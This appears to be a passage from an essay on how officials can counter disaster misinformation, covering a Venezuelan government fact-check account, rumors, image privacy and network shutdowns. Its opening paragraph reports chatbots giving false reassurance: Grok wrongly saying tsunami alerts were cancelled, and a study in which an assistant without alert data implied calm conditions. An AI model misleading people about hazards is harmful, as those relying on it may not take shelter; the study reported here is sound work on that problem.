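Some people ask a chatbot instead of checking the official alert. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that during the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, Grok incorrectly told users the alerts had been cancelled. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude on 69 cases with real US weather alerts.

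| What the assistant had | Cases of false reassurance |
|---|---|
| No access to the alerts | 26 of 69 (38%) |
| No access, and an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (45%) |
| The alerts | 0 of 69 |

The assistant misled by implying that conditions were calm, though it never explicitly denied that there was an alert. The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. Giving the assistant the alerts did solve it, although the assistant then raised some alarm in 87.5% of cases with no alert. More detailed instructions reduced that to zero. One person judged all the replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is plausible that a chatbot needs current facts from somebody who has them. It can help the council word its message once someone else has checked whether the bridge is standing.

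### "Miraflores al Momento"

The Venezuelan government published many official messages after the earthquakes of June 2026. It was already running an X account called "Miraflores al Momento", named after the presidential palace, which marks claims it disputes as "fake" with stamps that look like those of independent fact-checkers. According to Cazadores de Fake News, most of the denials rely on statements from the officials the claims are about. One kind of post relies on a single rescue worker's testimony, and another accuses a named foreign journalist of belonging to a "fake news" machine. The account also shows Delcy Rodríguez, the acting president, reading out casualty figures, and celebrates a survivor's embrace with her.

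Some of the denials may well be correct, but readers can't tell which, because the posts give them nothing to check. A stamp denying a claim about missing people was especially unlikely to settle the question when the government's own count was a tiny fraction of the UN's. Cazadores de Fake News adds that several officials leading the disaster response had links to earlier disinformation cases.

The government had also chosen a poor channel, X, which it had restricted since August 2024. Several internet providers began to lift the block after the earthquakes, but many of the people who needed answers may still not have seen the account.

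Independent fact-checkers then had to verify the official denials as well as the rumors. Cazadores de Fake News is one of those fact-checkers and a critic of the government, and it did not measure how the account affected public belief. But anyone can test its central complaint by checking whether a post includes evidence. Cazadores also accepts that official accounts can help, and credits the authorities and local fact-checkers with debunking the false tsunami alert.

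It proposes that state institutions, journalists, fact-checkers and aid groups validate casualty and damage figures together. An invented example shows why this could be worth the extra time. Suppose 10,000 people want to know about the bridge, an official post reaches half of them, and 40% of those believe it. The post then answers the question for 2,000 people. The council could raise this to 4,000 by reaching everyone, or by having an engineer and a local reporter confirm the answer, if that raised belief to 80% among the same 5,000.

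### When an answer is hard to give

The most obvious difficulty is that the facts may not be known yet. Officials can then describe what they are doing to find out, as the council did in its first message. They should be careful not to present a lack of reports as good news. Chicago's guide suggested that operators tell a driver, "We have no report of trouble in that area", and add that there shouldn't be any problems. That reassurance doesn't follow from the lack of reports, and Fadurudeen found chatbots making much the same mistake nearly sixty years later.

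Some rumors predict future events. In late 2026, social media posts predicted a national catastrophe and told Americans to prepare for at least 90 days off the grid, according to Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026). Officials can't disprove such a prediction with a photograph. They can only report what they know and explain which signs they are watching.

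Real pictures can also harm the people in them. Strangers who see a photograph of a child under rubble may learn of a death before the family does. Officials can often answer the public's question with a picture of a place, taken from far enough away that nobody is recognisable. For example, a picture of the fire engines is enough to show that rescuers have arrived. But officials should not use privacy as an excuse to hide damage. They can publish a map of collapsed buildings, which shows the scale of the disaster without showing victims' faces.

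Supplying information helps only if people can receive it. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the military shut down telecommunications while demand for news soared, according to RSIS's *Disasters and Disinformation* (2025). Officials can use battery radios, loudspeaker vans and printed notices when an earthquake has broken the network, but better messages won't help if the government has cut it on purpose. Relatives abroad and journalists will still look for pictures, and they may find only AI-generated ones.

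Finally, some people aren't looking for facts. A wartime analysis by the US Office of War Information, reproduced by MOI Digital, found that some people repeated rumors to express hatred, feel important or escape into a pleasant story. Many indifferent sharers have similar reasons.

### Whom an answer reaches

A real picture of the bridge helps sincere sharers most. They need no persuading to cooperate, because they were trying to find out what had happened or tell others, and the picture lets them do both. It reaches them only if someone they trust shares it where they look. The aunt may never visit the council's website, but she will open a photograph that a neighbour sends to the family chat.

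People who openly make AI tributes can keep making them, and fewer people will mistake a drawing of the bridge for news once they have seen a photograph of it. People who don't care whether the images they share are real may ignore the new information altogether.

Supplying the missing information suppresses little true content, since nobody has to delete or delay a post. It suppresses more if officials treat their own account as the only legitimate source and punish residents who publish something else. The other main drawback is that it takes up the time of people who may be needed at the river.

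The council doesn't need the cooperation of deliberate deceivers and attention-seekers, who won't give it. They benefit from an information gap because people are searching for something they can't find. RSIS describes profiteers using AI-made clickbait in Myanmar to earn advertising money, including a viral video that put temples in the wrong places in Mandalay. If real pictures were available, such posts would face more competition.

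Someone determined to deceive residents can respond by forging a council message with a time and a place. Journalists can use signed images to expose the forgery, but most residents will never check a signature. Someone who wants the mayor out can also invent claims faster than the council can send people to investigate them. Council staff should answer the claims that affect where people go that night and leave the rest until morning.
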